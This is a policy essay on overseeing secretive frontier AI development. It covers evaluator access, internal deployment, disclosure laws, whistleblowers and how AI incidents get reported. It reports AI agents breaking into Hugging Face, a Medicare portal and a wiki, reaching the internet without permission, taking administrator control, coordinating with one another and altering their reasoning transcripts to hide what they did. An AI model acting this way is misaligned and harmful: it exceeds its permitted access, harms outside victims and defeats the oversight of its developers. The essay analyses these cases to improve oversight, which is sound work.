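Giving a trusted outsider embedded and unredacted access can prevent much of the harm that secrecy does to a single evaluation. The outsider can examine models the public has never used, read the evidence behind a claim and ask the staff what is missing. Under METR's terms at Anthropic, the company also cannot simply suppress a bad finding, so METR's silence is stronger evidence that it found nothing bad. But such access does not extend to hidden projects, and METR still cannot examine a fault that is visible only in the architecture.

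The largest remaining loss is independent replication, in which a second team repeats the work to see whether it gets the same result. Anyone with the money and skill can repeat many tests on a released model, but nobody outside Anthropic and METR can repeat the November study, because most of its best evidence is secret. If METR misread the data, other researchers have little chance of finding the mistake. Anthropic planned to publish its own analysis, but it supplied the data, so its analysis would not be independent. Cryptographic checks might one day confirm that METR used genuine data, but not that METR interpreted the data correctly.

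A developer could give the same evidence to a second team, preferably one that someone else chose, and withhold the first team's conclusions until the second had finished. If the teams used different methods, this would address shared blind spots, though it would add a few more possible leaks. McCandlish's objection to publishing a roadmap would not apply, because the second team would also be bound to secrecy.

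The developer could also publish the evidence it had redacted once competitors had learned the methods for themselves. Many more researchers could then check the original conclusion, but the developer would probably have trained several newer models by the time they found any mistake.

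## Who can oversee a project that has gone secret?

The evaluators who work inside Anthropic and OpenAI are there because the companies invited them. Regulators, legislators and courts can demand answers without an invitation, and a company's staff and directors already work inside it, but none of them can ask whether a model is safe if they do not know it exists.

### Models that never leave the company

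Internal deployment lets a company use a powerful model that no customer has seen. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report from the evaluator Apollo Research, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) predict that companies will first use their most advanced AI systems internally and will never release some of them. AI research may be the most valuable internal use. A company whose models speed up its research can build better models sooner, and these speed up its research again. Selling access to such a model would help the company's competitors, so a company that is pulling ahead may release less.

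The report mainly covers two dangers. A model helping to build its successors might covertly pursue aims its developers did not intend. Or the people who control a project might gain enough economic and political power to threaten democratic institutions before anyone outside noticed.

Internal models often have fewer restrictions than public ones. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) explains that companies do research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. A company may also let an internal model read its private code, start training runs or direct other AI systems. When a public model misbehaves, users complain, researchers test it and journalists write about it, but an internal model produces none of these signals.

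In April 2025 Stix and colleagues knew of no public evidence on whether companies ran internal models with weak safeguards, but some has since emerged. OpenAI has said it deliberately left safeguards off in the test during which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Gioino reports that Anthropic's models lacked the monitoring the company uses on public versions when they broke into three companies. Alan Chan of GovAI told reporters in September 2026 that internal models "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing". His colleague Sam Manning said OpenAI's agents had tried to cover their tracks and alter the transcripts of their reasoning. Chan added that the AI tools investigators used to review the agents' records were very unreliable. Even an overseer with every record might therefore have missed what happened.

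Chan did not blame missing safeguards for any particular incident. Both companies were running tests, and a developer has good reason to remove safeguards to test what a model can do, so the incidents are weaker evidence about everyday use. But the Hugging Face attack had a victim outside OpenAI that could report it. If a model had done similar damage only to its developer's own systems, the public might never have heard about it.

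### What regulators receive

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires the largest AI developers to disclose how they manage catastrophic risks. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* is closely modelled on it and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, and companies that sign its code of practice accept more detailed duties. The table compares the rules for the largest developers.

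| Law | What developers must publish | What they may withhold | Who receives more | What protects whistleblowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each new model they release | What they must withhold to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to obey the law | California's Office of Emergency Services, which gets confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Protection for staff who handle the risk of serious incidents |
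| RAISE Act | Much the same | Much the same | An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which gets similar summaries | Nothing in the act itself |
| EU AI Act and code | A summary of training data and, under the code, summaries of safety documents where these help to assess or reduce risk | Details that would weaken safeguards or expose sensitive business information | The European Commission's AI Office, which gets fuller safety documents | The EU's general whistleblower directive, which covers breaches of the Act |

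In California and New York, a developer must publish a report on a model once it makes the model available to somebody else. The states deal with internal use mainly through the confidential summaries, which are normally due every three months. A developer in California can set another reasonable schedule by informing the state in writing, while in New York the regulator has to agree to it. The developer's published framework must also explain how it manages the risks of internal use, and how it reviews them before it uses a model "extensively" inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that neither law defines "extensively".

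The regulator also has to trust the summaries, because neither law requires the developer to attach its test results. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January and retrains it a little every day in February. By March the model may be far more capable, but the company decides for itself whether any change was large enough to disclose.

European law may reach further. The AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service for its "own use", and its exemption for scientific research is narrow. Kwon and Casper think most internal models would fall under the Act, because one of its recitals treats a model as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system in use. But they also say regulators would not get detailed reports on purely internal models, because developers owe those reports only when they place a model on the market. These claims are hard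 to reconcile, since if an internal model counts as being on the market under the recital, its developer may owe a detailed report. Kwon and Casper say key boundaries of the Act remain untested.

Even a regulator with strong powers needs to know which companies to investigate. A bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would let the Department of Energy request code, training data and model weights, but a company that had released nothing would have given officials no reason to ask. New York partly solves this by making large developers register. The registration lists a company's owners, offices and contacts, but not its models.

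A regulator becomes a more attractive target as it learns more. The New York State Legislature therefore told the new office to protect reports on internal use from intruders and to let only authorised staff read them.

### Staff who know that something is wrong

Regulators who receive only summaries rely on the company's staff to tell them what is missing. Compartmentalisation makes staff less likely to do so, because each person may know only part of the problem, as at Oak Ridge.

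SB 53's whistleblower rules cover only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who finds a fault while doing other work may not qualify. Large developers must give covered employees an anonymous way to report concerns internally and monthly updates on any investigation. New York's legislators dropped whistleblower protection from the final version of their act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Staff there must rely on general employment law.

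In June 2024 more than a dozen current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence", an open letter arguing that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid effective oversight (Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024)). They wanted an anonymous way to raise concerns with a company's board, regulators and independent organisations (VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn*). They also asked companies not to punish staff who disclosed confidential information about risks after other ways of raising concerns had failed.

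SB 53 protects covered employees who take such concerns to the state attorney general, to federal authorities or to people inside the company with the power to act. It does not protect staff who tell an independent organisation such as METR, even though outside evaluators may understand a technical warning better than a prosecutor would.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 involved contact with an outside evaluator. On 1 October, the company said it had parted ways with three people who had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The Wall Street Journal identified them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling 'sensitive' info*. Korbak was on the safety team, and the other two worked on alignment.

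OpenAI accused the three safety researchers it fired of, among other things, passing material to an outside AI safety organisation. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* notes that the reports named neither the information nor the organisation. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR and Redwood Research while they investigated the Hugging Face attack, but the Wall Street Journal did not connect this work with his dismissal.

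The three researchers replied in an open letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees. They denied wrongdoing and said they had acted within their duties, according to the Russian security journalist Antipov (2026), in *Следить за мыслями ИИ становится сложнее. Трое уволенных сотрудников OpenAI бьют тревогу*. They argued that this kind of work requires constantly exchanging information with outside organisations, because even the largest developers cannot find every danger alone. They also said they were not the source of a recent article in The Information about security concerns over OpenAI's latest model, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says it has fired three researchers for violating sensitive information policy* (2026).

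The letter warned that remaining staff might now keep quiet about safety problems or refuse to work with evaluators. It asked OpenAI to continue independent audits and set clear rules on what employees may share. It also asked the company not to develop model designs that would make reasoning even harder to monitor.

OpenAI said on 9 October that its investigation had found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the letter described, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In its full statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, OpenAI agreed with the researchers that developers need to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring, but did not explain what the further breach was.

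Outsiders cannot tell from these statements who is right. All three researchers had posted publicly about AI safety in the weeks before. On 11 September Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy that he was allowed to say so. His post supports OpenAI's claim that it tolerates criticism, though the company announced the dismissals less than three weeks later.

The two accounts may conflict less than they seem to. The researchers' request for clearer rules suggests that the existing ones were vague, and if so, they could have broken one in good faith. The dismissals could frighten their colleagues even if OpenAI was entitled to make them. The company had already dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks in 2024, according to Silicon UK's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. One was Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written the internal memo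 criticising the company's security.

OpenAI may have good reasons not to publish its evidence, such as the researchers' privacy or the sensitivity of what they shared. But silence would also protect OpenAI if the evidence were weak. An independent person, who could be appointed by OpenAI's board, could read the evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it supported the dismissals.

### Boards and the White House accord

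Directors can demand to see anything in the company, but they get most of their information from its executives. A former OpenAI researcher told the consultants at Gladstone AI that the board's function was "to pretend to oversee the company". Some current employees disagreed.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an agreement that gives boards a larger role. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, as Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports. It has four layers:

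1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

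The first layer covers training, so the accord applies even to unreleased models. The auditor's direct line to the board committee is also useful, because executives cannot easily filter the findings.

The accord's auditing terms lack detail, however. It does not establish a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The four points, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, do not specify what the auditor may see or whether anyone outside the company will read the results. A company could therefore choose a friendly auditor, restrict its access and keep the report private. The signatories plan to meet to set common standards, and say it may make sense to turn these steps into law later. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating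 ambition*, sums up the terms as telling the companies to press ahead, be optimistic and police themselves.

### The case for a protected national project

Some people who fear sabotage want the government to have a much larger role in AI development. In *America's Superintelligence Project*, Harris and Harris (2025) describe how the United States could build superintelligence with government backing. They run Gladstone AI, an American firm that advises on AI and national security, and they interviewed more than 100 specialists, including former special forces operators and AI company staff.

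Harris and Harris argue that Chinese intelligence has almost certainly penetrated every leading American AI developer. In the scenario that worries them most, an American company comes close to superintelligence and China steals what it needs to catch up. China then covertly sabotages the company's work while Chinese firms finish their own system. American intelligence agencies are not allowed to spy on American companies, so at times China could know more than the US government about OpenAI's latest advances. Harris and Harris also say that companies crack down on researchers they suspect of talking to the government.

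They think nobody can make existing data centres secure enough to withstand China, because many of the parts come from Chinese factories and good security has to be part of the original design. The project would therefore need new data centres. It would also work with spies and hackers who disrupt rival projects abroad.

Harris and Harris expect the project's energy use to reveal it. They considered splitting the project among several sites, but intelligence specialists told them the links between the sites would be too vulnerable. Secrecy would therefore protect only what happened inside the project. They expect China to respond by speeding up its own work and trying to disrupt the American project, so the plan might provoke the sabotage it is meant to prevent.

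Much of the evidence comes from people the report does not name, so readers cannot check it. The claim that China has penetrated every leading developer is plausible, and security experts inside the companies reportedly assume it is true. That assumption is sensible for planning defences, but it does not prove the claim.

The report suggests several safeguards for oversight. Several people would have to approve major decisions independently. The oversight team would talk directly and constantly to the researchers, since the report accuses some companies of using their policy staff to filter what officials hear. Researchers would have a duty to report problems and legal protection when they did. If a model became too persuasive, nobody on the project could use it alone. The project would also need a way to stop if it discovered a serious security breach or if its overseers were losing control.

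The model for this is the chain of command for nuclear weapons. Harris and Harris acknowledge that the operator of a nuclear weapon can decide little more than where to aim it and whether to launch, while the user of a powerful AI system can ask for almost anything. Those who approve the system's use would therefore have to examine the user's instructions. The report leaves many of the hardest questions open, including how many people should approve a decision and how to keep the project's leaders answerable to elected officials.

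### Power in the hands of the cleared

The main objection to a secret project is that it would give great power to the few people allowed inside. Harris and Harris accept this. They write that, for security, "the group in control needs to remain small", and that a project with perfect security and a controllable superintelligence would leave a handful of people in charge of the most powerful technology ever built.

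Security clearances make a secret project harder to oversee. If the project's leaders influence who receives a clearance, they can keep out a critic and say that the reasons are secret. An overseer who gets in and finds something wrong can tell only other people with clearances, most of whom will also work on the project. As AI systems take over more of the research, fewer humans will need access, so there will be fewer potential whistleblowers.

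A private developer could concentrate power just as much as a government project. Harris and Harris quote a researcher who worried that OpenAI's innermost circle might shrink to one man, the company's president, Greg Brockman. A government project would at least have elected leaders formally responsible for it, who could require the safeguards their report proposes. If companies are already becoming as secretive as government programmes, a government takeover may not reduce openness much.

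Some legal protections may stop applying to an AI project when it becomes most secret. The New York State Legislature excluded risks from the "lawful activity of the federal government" from its definition of catastrophic risk, and the EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

### Legislators, courts and the public

Legislators can change the law or refuse to fund a project, but they first have to learn what is happening. In California, state officials may pass reports of critical safety incidents to the Legislature, the governor and the federal government, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). From 2028, New York's AI office will send an annual report to the governor and legislative leaders. The report must combine and anonymise information about incidents, and leave out anything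 that would compromise a developer's trade secrets or cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Legislators may therefore be able to see that serious incidents are becoming more common, but not which company is responsible.

Classified work is even harder for legislators to follow. An American president can limit notice of the most sensitive covert operations to eight congressional leaders. They can object in private, but they cannot explain their objections to voters or ask most experts for advice.

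Courts can force both sides to produce evidence, but only once somebody brings a case. Under the RAISE Act, only New York's attorney general can do so. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The large developers it covers have annual revenues of more than $500 million, so the first fine would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue. In a case about a classified project, the federal government could also ask the judge to exclude evidence as a state secret.

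The public sees the least. It can read the published frameworks and model reports, and see that a company is building a huge data centre. But both states exempt incident reports and summaries of internal risks from their public records laws, so the public may learn about an internal model only if the company announces it, an employee speaks out or something goes wrong outside the company.

### Is a redaction genuine or convenient?

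An American court case shows how a claim of secrecy can mislead an overseer. In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilian engineers sued the government, and the Air Force refused to hand over its accident report, saying it contained military secrets. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) the Supreme Court accepted that claim without reading the report. About half a century later, a daughter of one of the engineers found the declassified version, which described mechanical failures and mistakes but contained almost nothing about the secret equipment.

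Even then, the families could not get the case reopened. In 2005 an appeals court held that the Air Force might reasonably have feared revealing details of the aircraft itself. A redaction can therefore have a defensible security reason and still hide an embarrassing failure.

AI developers can make similar claims. Both American state laws let them redact published documents on several grounds. They have to describe what kind of information they removed and why, as the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) explains for California. But the RAISE Act requires this description only "to the extent permitted by the concerns that justify redaction", so a company can say that even its reasons are too sensitive to publish.

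*America's Superintelligence Project* is itself heavily redacted, and Harris and Harris randomised the length of the gaps. One gap interrupts a passage about using AI to disable an adversary's capabilities, and it is easy to imagine a security reason for it. Another follows a sentence about Aschenbrenner's dismissal from OpenAI. That gap might protect a source or hide an accusation that Harris and Harris could not prove, and readers cannot tell which.

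An overseer who can see the full text should ask the developer to describe an attack that the redacted words would make easier. The developer can quickly do this for a network diagram or an unfixed flaw. It usually can't do so for the fact that a model failed a safety test, though it might for the method that made the model fail. If removing two sentences of technical detail would make the finding safe to publish, the developer has no security reason to remove the whole page.

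Overseers can also ask who else has the information. A company that shows it to investors or business partners probably does not think a foreign government would use it to destroy a data centre. The company may still have a legitimate commercial reason to keep it from the public, but it should then call it a trade secret. Security reasons for secrecy can also expire. The location of a weakness is no longer useful to an attacker once the developer has fixed it everywhere, so a redaction that was justified in March may not be by September.

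A pattern of redactions can be more revealing than any single one. If a developer removes most of its bad results but publishes good results from the same kind of test, security is probably not the reason, because good and bad results would usually reveal the same methods.

Overseers can make these checks without reading every secret. Suppose a developer makes 50 redactions and 10 of them have no good security reason. A regulator that picks five at random and reads them on the developer's premises has about a 69 per cent chance of finding at least one of the bad ones. If it reads ten, the chance rises to about 92 per cent, with 40 still unread. This works only if the regulator has someone who can recognise an unjustified redaction, and if the developer does not know in advance which passages the regulator will choose.

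New York's RAISE Act provides part of what such a system would need. It makes developers keep the unredacted information for five years, so there is something to inspect. It also forbids materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk. That might cover a false reason for a redaction, though the act exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. But its redaction rules do not require developers to show the full version to anyone.

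## How can incidents be reported without helping an attacker?

An overseer can take months to check a redacted safety report, but an incident report may be urgent because the fault behind it could already be harming someone else. An incident report can warn others with the same weakness, bring in people who can fix it, help the industry learn from the failure and let outsiders hold the company to account.

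Incident reports serve several purposes, and each calls for different information. A warning has to arrive quickly and describe what to look for, but it need not identify who was to blame. The people repairing the fault need exact technical detail, but few others do. Lessons about causes can wait for a full investigation. Accountability usually depends most on dates and decisions, such as when managers learned of a problem and what they did next, and these facts would seldom help anyone break in.

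Attackers can learn from a report too. It may describe a weakness that other companies have not repaired, or reveal which alarms did and did not go off. It may also confirm that an attack worked. Most thieves can see what they have stolen, but someone who plants bad text in a model's training data may wait months for the finished model and still not know whether the text had any effect. If the developer announces that it has found a backdoor, the attacker learns that the method is worth using again.

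### When does disclosure help security?

Computer security specialists often say "there is no security through obscurity", while a Second World War slogan was "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the law professor Peter Swire (2004) reconciles the two by asking separately how much a disclosure would help attackers and how much it would help defenders. The table gives an example of each of his four categories.

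| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Helps attackers little | Public domain: the address of a data centre that is already on maps | Open source: the design of an encryption method, which experts can check for mistakes |
| Helps attackers a lot | Military: the positions of security cameras | Information sharing: signs of a hacking campaign that may threaten other companies |

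Secrecy works best against an attacker who gets only one try. A hacker who can easily test a firewall thousands of times will soon find out what it blocks, whether or not the owner keeps quiet. *Swire on Disclosure* (Shostack + Friends Blog, 2004) explains Swire's variable L, which is how much an attacker learns from each attack. An attacker who poisons training data gets few tries and little feedback, so L is low and secrecy helps more than it does against ordinary hacking. But other developers may have collected the same poisoned text and need a warning, so many reports of sabotage belong in Swire's information-sharing category.

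Swire concludes that disclosure helps defenders most when a system has many users, nobody can warn only the friendly ones, and no central authority can make them all improve their defences. Frontier AI developers are few enough to warn in private, but their customers are too numerous, so a developer whose released model is corrupt may have to warn the public.

When Swire shared the paper on a security mailing list, Dave Aitel (2004), of the security firm Immunity, objected that it understated the difference between computers and physical property. People notice when a chair is stolen, but they may not notice when their computer is hacked. If Aitel is right, reporting matters even more, because some victims will find out only if somebody tells them.

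A company may also keep quiet about an incident for reasons unrelated to attackers. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* (Swire, 2006) treats security and competition as largely independent. A developer might have no security reason to hide a failed training run but still not want its investors to hear about it.

### Telling the right people first

The software industry has a way to separate these audiences. In staged disclosure, also called responsible or coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the company that makes the software. The company releases a fix, and the finder then publishes the details. Many finders set a deadline, often 90 days, after which they publish even if the fix isn't ready. Without a deadline, the company could ignore the flaw for as long as nobody else knew about it.

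*On the Mismatch of Disclosure Practices in Security and Privacy Research* (Koch, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes this practice as effectively a requirement for academic papers that reveal security flaws. It is less established in privacy research, where only 4 of the 19 papers examined reported such a disclosure.

The order of disclosure seems to matter. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, a study of how attackers take up known software flaws, found that attacks spread faster after full disclosure than after limited disclosure. Disclosure may also help defenders less when they are already overburdened, according to an LSE article.

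OpenAI disclosed the incident in stages after its agents attacked Hugging Face. It privately told the maker of an internal software service about the flaws the agents had exploited, and published an outline of the incident on 21 July 2026. It published the details in a technical report on 26 August, after helping the maker test repairs.

Makers of ordinary software can often produce a repair within weeks and deliver it to most users through automatic updates. But a corrupted model may need retraining, and nobody can update the copies of an open model that people have already downloaded. A 90-day disclosure deadline might pass before a repair exists. The developer could then tell users which versions to stop using, without revealing what triggers the fault.

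### Bug, attack or the model itself?

Staged disclosure begins once someone has identified a flaw, but a developer that fears sabotage may at first see only that a training run has gone wrong. It may need weeks to find out whether the cause was a bug, an attack or the model's own behaviour.

The two companies in the Hugging Face case classified the same events differently. Hugging Face treated them as an intrusion and, according to MyJoyOnline, reported it to the police. Its public notice of 16 July, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), described the intruder as an autonomous AI agent system, but the company did not yet know whose it was.

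OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In late May an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and responders traced the activity to a test of hacking skills but advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents' activity made an internal service fail, and investigators then discovered that agents had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service and resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet again.

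Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. Part of the failure was misclassification. The June responders seem to have thought they were seeing a test behaving oddly rather than an attack in progress, and the leaders in charge of incident response did not grasp the importance of the agents' messages. OpenAI admits in its technical report that such behaviour does not always fit its usual categories of safety and security incidents.

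Each company also held only part of the evidence. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Three days later, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its investigation and had found the name of an OpenAI server. The companies compared their findings and established the connection within a day.

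A developer that reports only confirmed attacks will report late. Suppose that other developers must do 1 unit of work to check their systems after a warning, and that an early warning of a real attack saves them 50 units. The warning is worth it to them if the chance of an attack exceeds 2 per cent.

The company sending the warning has less to gain than those receiving it. Suppose it loses 10 through bad publicity whatever the cause of the incident, and gains 20 from others' help if the attack is real. It will then wait to report until the chance of an attack exceeds 50 per cent. A confidential report that reduces the loss from bad publicity to 1 would lower this threshold to 5 per cent. Confidentiality can therefore lead companies to report earlier, as well as keep information from attackers.

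Early reports will often be wrong. If developers send warnings when the chance of an attack is only 2 per cent, 49 in 50 will be false alarms, and recipients may start to ignore them. Developers can reduce this problem by describing what they have seen and how sure they are of the cause. "Our training run lost quality and we do not know why" is a useful report to a confidential recipient, and it lets the developer avoid accusing a foreign government over what may turn out to be a software bug.

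### How long did companies wait?

The table compares three incidents involving OpenAI. The Medicare intrusion happened on 18 June US time, which was 19 June in Australia.

| Incident | When OpenAI knew | When a government learned | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker enters OpenAI's internal messaging system, early 2023 | By April 2023 | OpenAI did not tell law enforcement | July 2024, from The New York Times |
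| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | First alarm on 27 June, link to Hugging Face on 20 July | Hugging Face told the police, apparently before OpenAI knew | 16 July from Hugging Face, 21 July from OpenAI |
| An OpenAI agent breaks into Australia's Medicare statistics portal, 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September | 23 September, from Australia's prime minister |

*A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too* (2024), a New York Times article republished by The Star, bases its account of the 2023 breach on two unnamed people. OpenAI executives told staff about the breach at a meeting in April 2023. They knew of nothing that linked the hacker to another state and thought he was acting privately, so they did not tell the FBI. The FBI, which investigates foreign spies, might have been able to test that belief. The public learned of the breach through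 a leak about 15 months after the meeting.

OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident much faster, counting from when it found the connection. It told Hugging Face the same day and the public the next. But the public waited 24 days from the first alarm in June. Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* said OpenAI noticed the break-in only after Hugging Face had contained it and the FBI knew about it, which fits the dates OpenAI later published. OpenAI also had little chance of keeping the incident quiet, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and found evidence pointing to OpenAI.

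In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) called its findings preliminary and said it was publishing them to help defenders. A week later it added that the agents had used exposed login details for four accounts on four other services. Because it published early, OpenAI had to revise its account in public, but others could use what it already knew. On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity and electronic intelligence agency, cited the incident in a notice about the risks of AI agents. Neither the agency nor OpenAI yet knew that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal five weeks earlier.

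OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion while reviewing old records after the Hugging Face attack. An internal agent researching medical spending had got around the portal's restrictions and read non-public files. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents a minister released to parliament, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August. Twenty-nine days later, OpenAI reported it to the responsible agency, Services Australia, by emailing the agency's address for tips from the public.

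Services Australia's security staff did not see the email until the following afternoon. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and told the Australian Signals Directorate that day, as Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal* reports. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. Officials meanwhile worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed the breach in New York and criticised the company's delay, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). He also wanted to know why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion.

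OpenAI attributed its delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. On 6 October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that he said the company had learned to inform victims "even with partial information". Kwon also agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the intrusion without OpenAI's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Aitel described this situation, in which a victim does not know about a break-in.

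A faster reporting rule would have shortened only part of the delay, because about 54 of the 83 days between the intrusion and the email passed before OpenAI recorded the incident. By October, its review of old records had led it to notify more than 100 organisations worldwide. The company was spending more than $500,000 a day on that work, so detection can cost far more than writing a report.

In another case, OpenAI did not confirm that its agents had taken over a wiki until Reuters reported the takeover. According to Fortune (2026), unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known for weeks and that executives had pressed them to keep quiet. OpenAI denied that its lawyers had pressured employees, which does not fully answer the claim about executives. It also argued that the industry has no standard for disclosing incidents of unintended model behavior.

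Anthropic was also slow to disclose break-ins by its models. It reported them on 30 July 2026, but they happened during tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency, so the public heard of the earliest tests at least three months later.

OpenAI explained its delays by saying that no customer data had been stolen in the 2023 case, that it needed to establish the facts in the Medicare case, and that there was no industry standard in the wiki case. It did not cite the risk of helping an attacker as a reason for any of the delays. In each case, it could have confidentially notified the victim or a government.

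The security argument for withholding information is stronger for raw records. In a letter to Sam Altman on 2 September, the US congressman Greg Casar (2026) called OpenAI's answers about its incidents insufficient and complained that it had not released the logs he requested. Those logs may contain login details and working attack methods, so publishing them could do harm. OpenAI could still let congressional staff read them under supervision. After the Hugging Face disclosure, Peter Wildeford told Common Dreams that governments could not rely on AI companies to volunteer useful safety information.

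### What the law makes developers report

California, New York and the European Union all have rules on reporting serious AI incidents, though New York's are not yet in force.

| Rules | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Injury or death caused by tampering with or stealing weights, or by loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Office of Emergency Services; in the 24-hour cases, a suitable authority such as the police | Exempt from public records law |
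| New York's RAISE Act | Much the same | 72 hours | The new office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt from public records law |
| The EU's AI Act and its code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | Without undue delay under the Act; 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Officials must protect trade secrets and other confidential information |

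These rules would miss some of the most relevant incidents. SB 53 was in force when the Medicare and Hugging Face intrusions happened, but nobody was injured in either. The trigger for deception might cover the Hugging Face intrusion, because OpenAI found that its models had sometimes tried to alter records to hide their cheating. But the deception must also show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. OpenAI's test was meant to provoke hacking, not deception, so lawyers could argue either way.

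Covert sabotage of a training run would usually fall outside the American rules too. SB 53 covers stolen or altered weights, but only once somebody has died or been injured. If an attacker makes a model perform badly and the developer abandons it, the damage is only commercial, and a second developer with the same poisoned data would receive no warning.

The European code fits such cases better, because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches even if nobody is injured. A company that signs it should normally send a first report on such a breach within five days of learning that its model was involved, followed by updates and a final report. This lets the company report while it is still investigating. It is less clear how the code applies to a model that has never left the company, or to a victim outside Europe.

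Deadlines that run from discovery also give the company some room to decide when a suspicion became a discovery. In the Hugging Face case, the deadline could have run from 27 June, 5 July or 20 July. A rule could avoid this by counting from a specified event, such as an agent reaching the internet without permission, whatever the cause.

Australia is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents, which OpenAI says it would welcome. The Medicare case suggests such a rule should also name the office to contact, since OpenAI's email went to a mailbox that staff checked only once a day.

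### A threat fusion centre

A report helps more people if somebody compares it with other reports. In *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (2026), the national-security specialist Rebecca Hersman proposes an AI threat fusion centre. Fusion centres combine information that separate agencies and companies hold. Several American think tanks have made related proposals, and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy has called for a "federal fusion point for AI risk information".

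On 12 June 2026 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 model and the safeguarded version, Fable 5, because their safeguards could be bypassed. Anthropic considered the problem narrow, and restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government. Hersman says the two sides improvised the rules during the dispute because they had no shared set of facts. She expects the next crisis to concern biological weapons, where companies and officials have no established way to share information and much of what the government knows about malicious actors is classified.

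A fusion centre could also help detect sabotage. One developer's unexplained failure may be a bug, but if three developers report trouble with the same data source, an attack or a shared fault becomes much more likely. The centre could ask intelligence agencies whether a foreign government was involved, which OpenAI's executives had to guess in 2023. It could then warn other developers about the data source without naming the companies that reported it.

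Hersman is mainly concerned with people misusing finished models, so the centre would need a wider remit to cover attacks on developers. It would also hold a collection of unrepaired weaknesses that would be valuable to attackers. It could reduce that risk by storing only the signs others should look for and leaving full technical details with the company.

Trust may be the harder problem. A company that has seen the government withdraw a competitor's model may hesitate to tell officials about a fault in its own. Foreign victims would also depend on an American agency to warn them, and that agency might want to keep the information secret.

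### What AI could borrow from aviation

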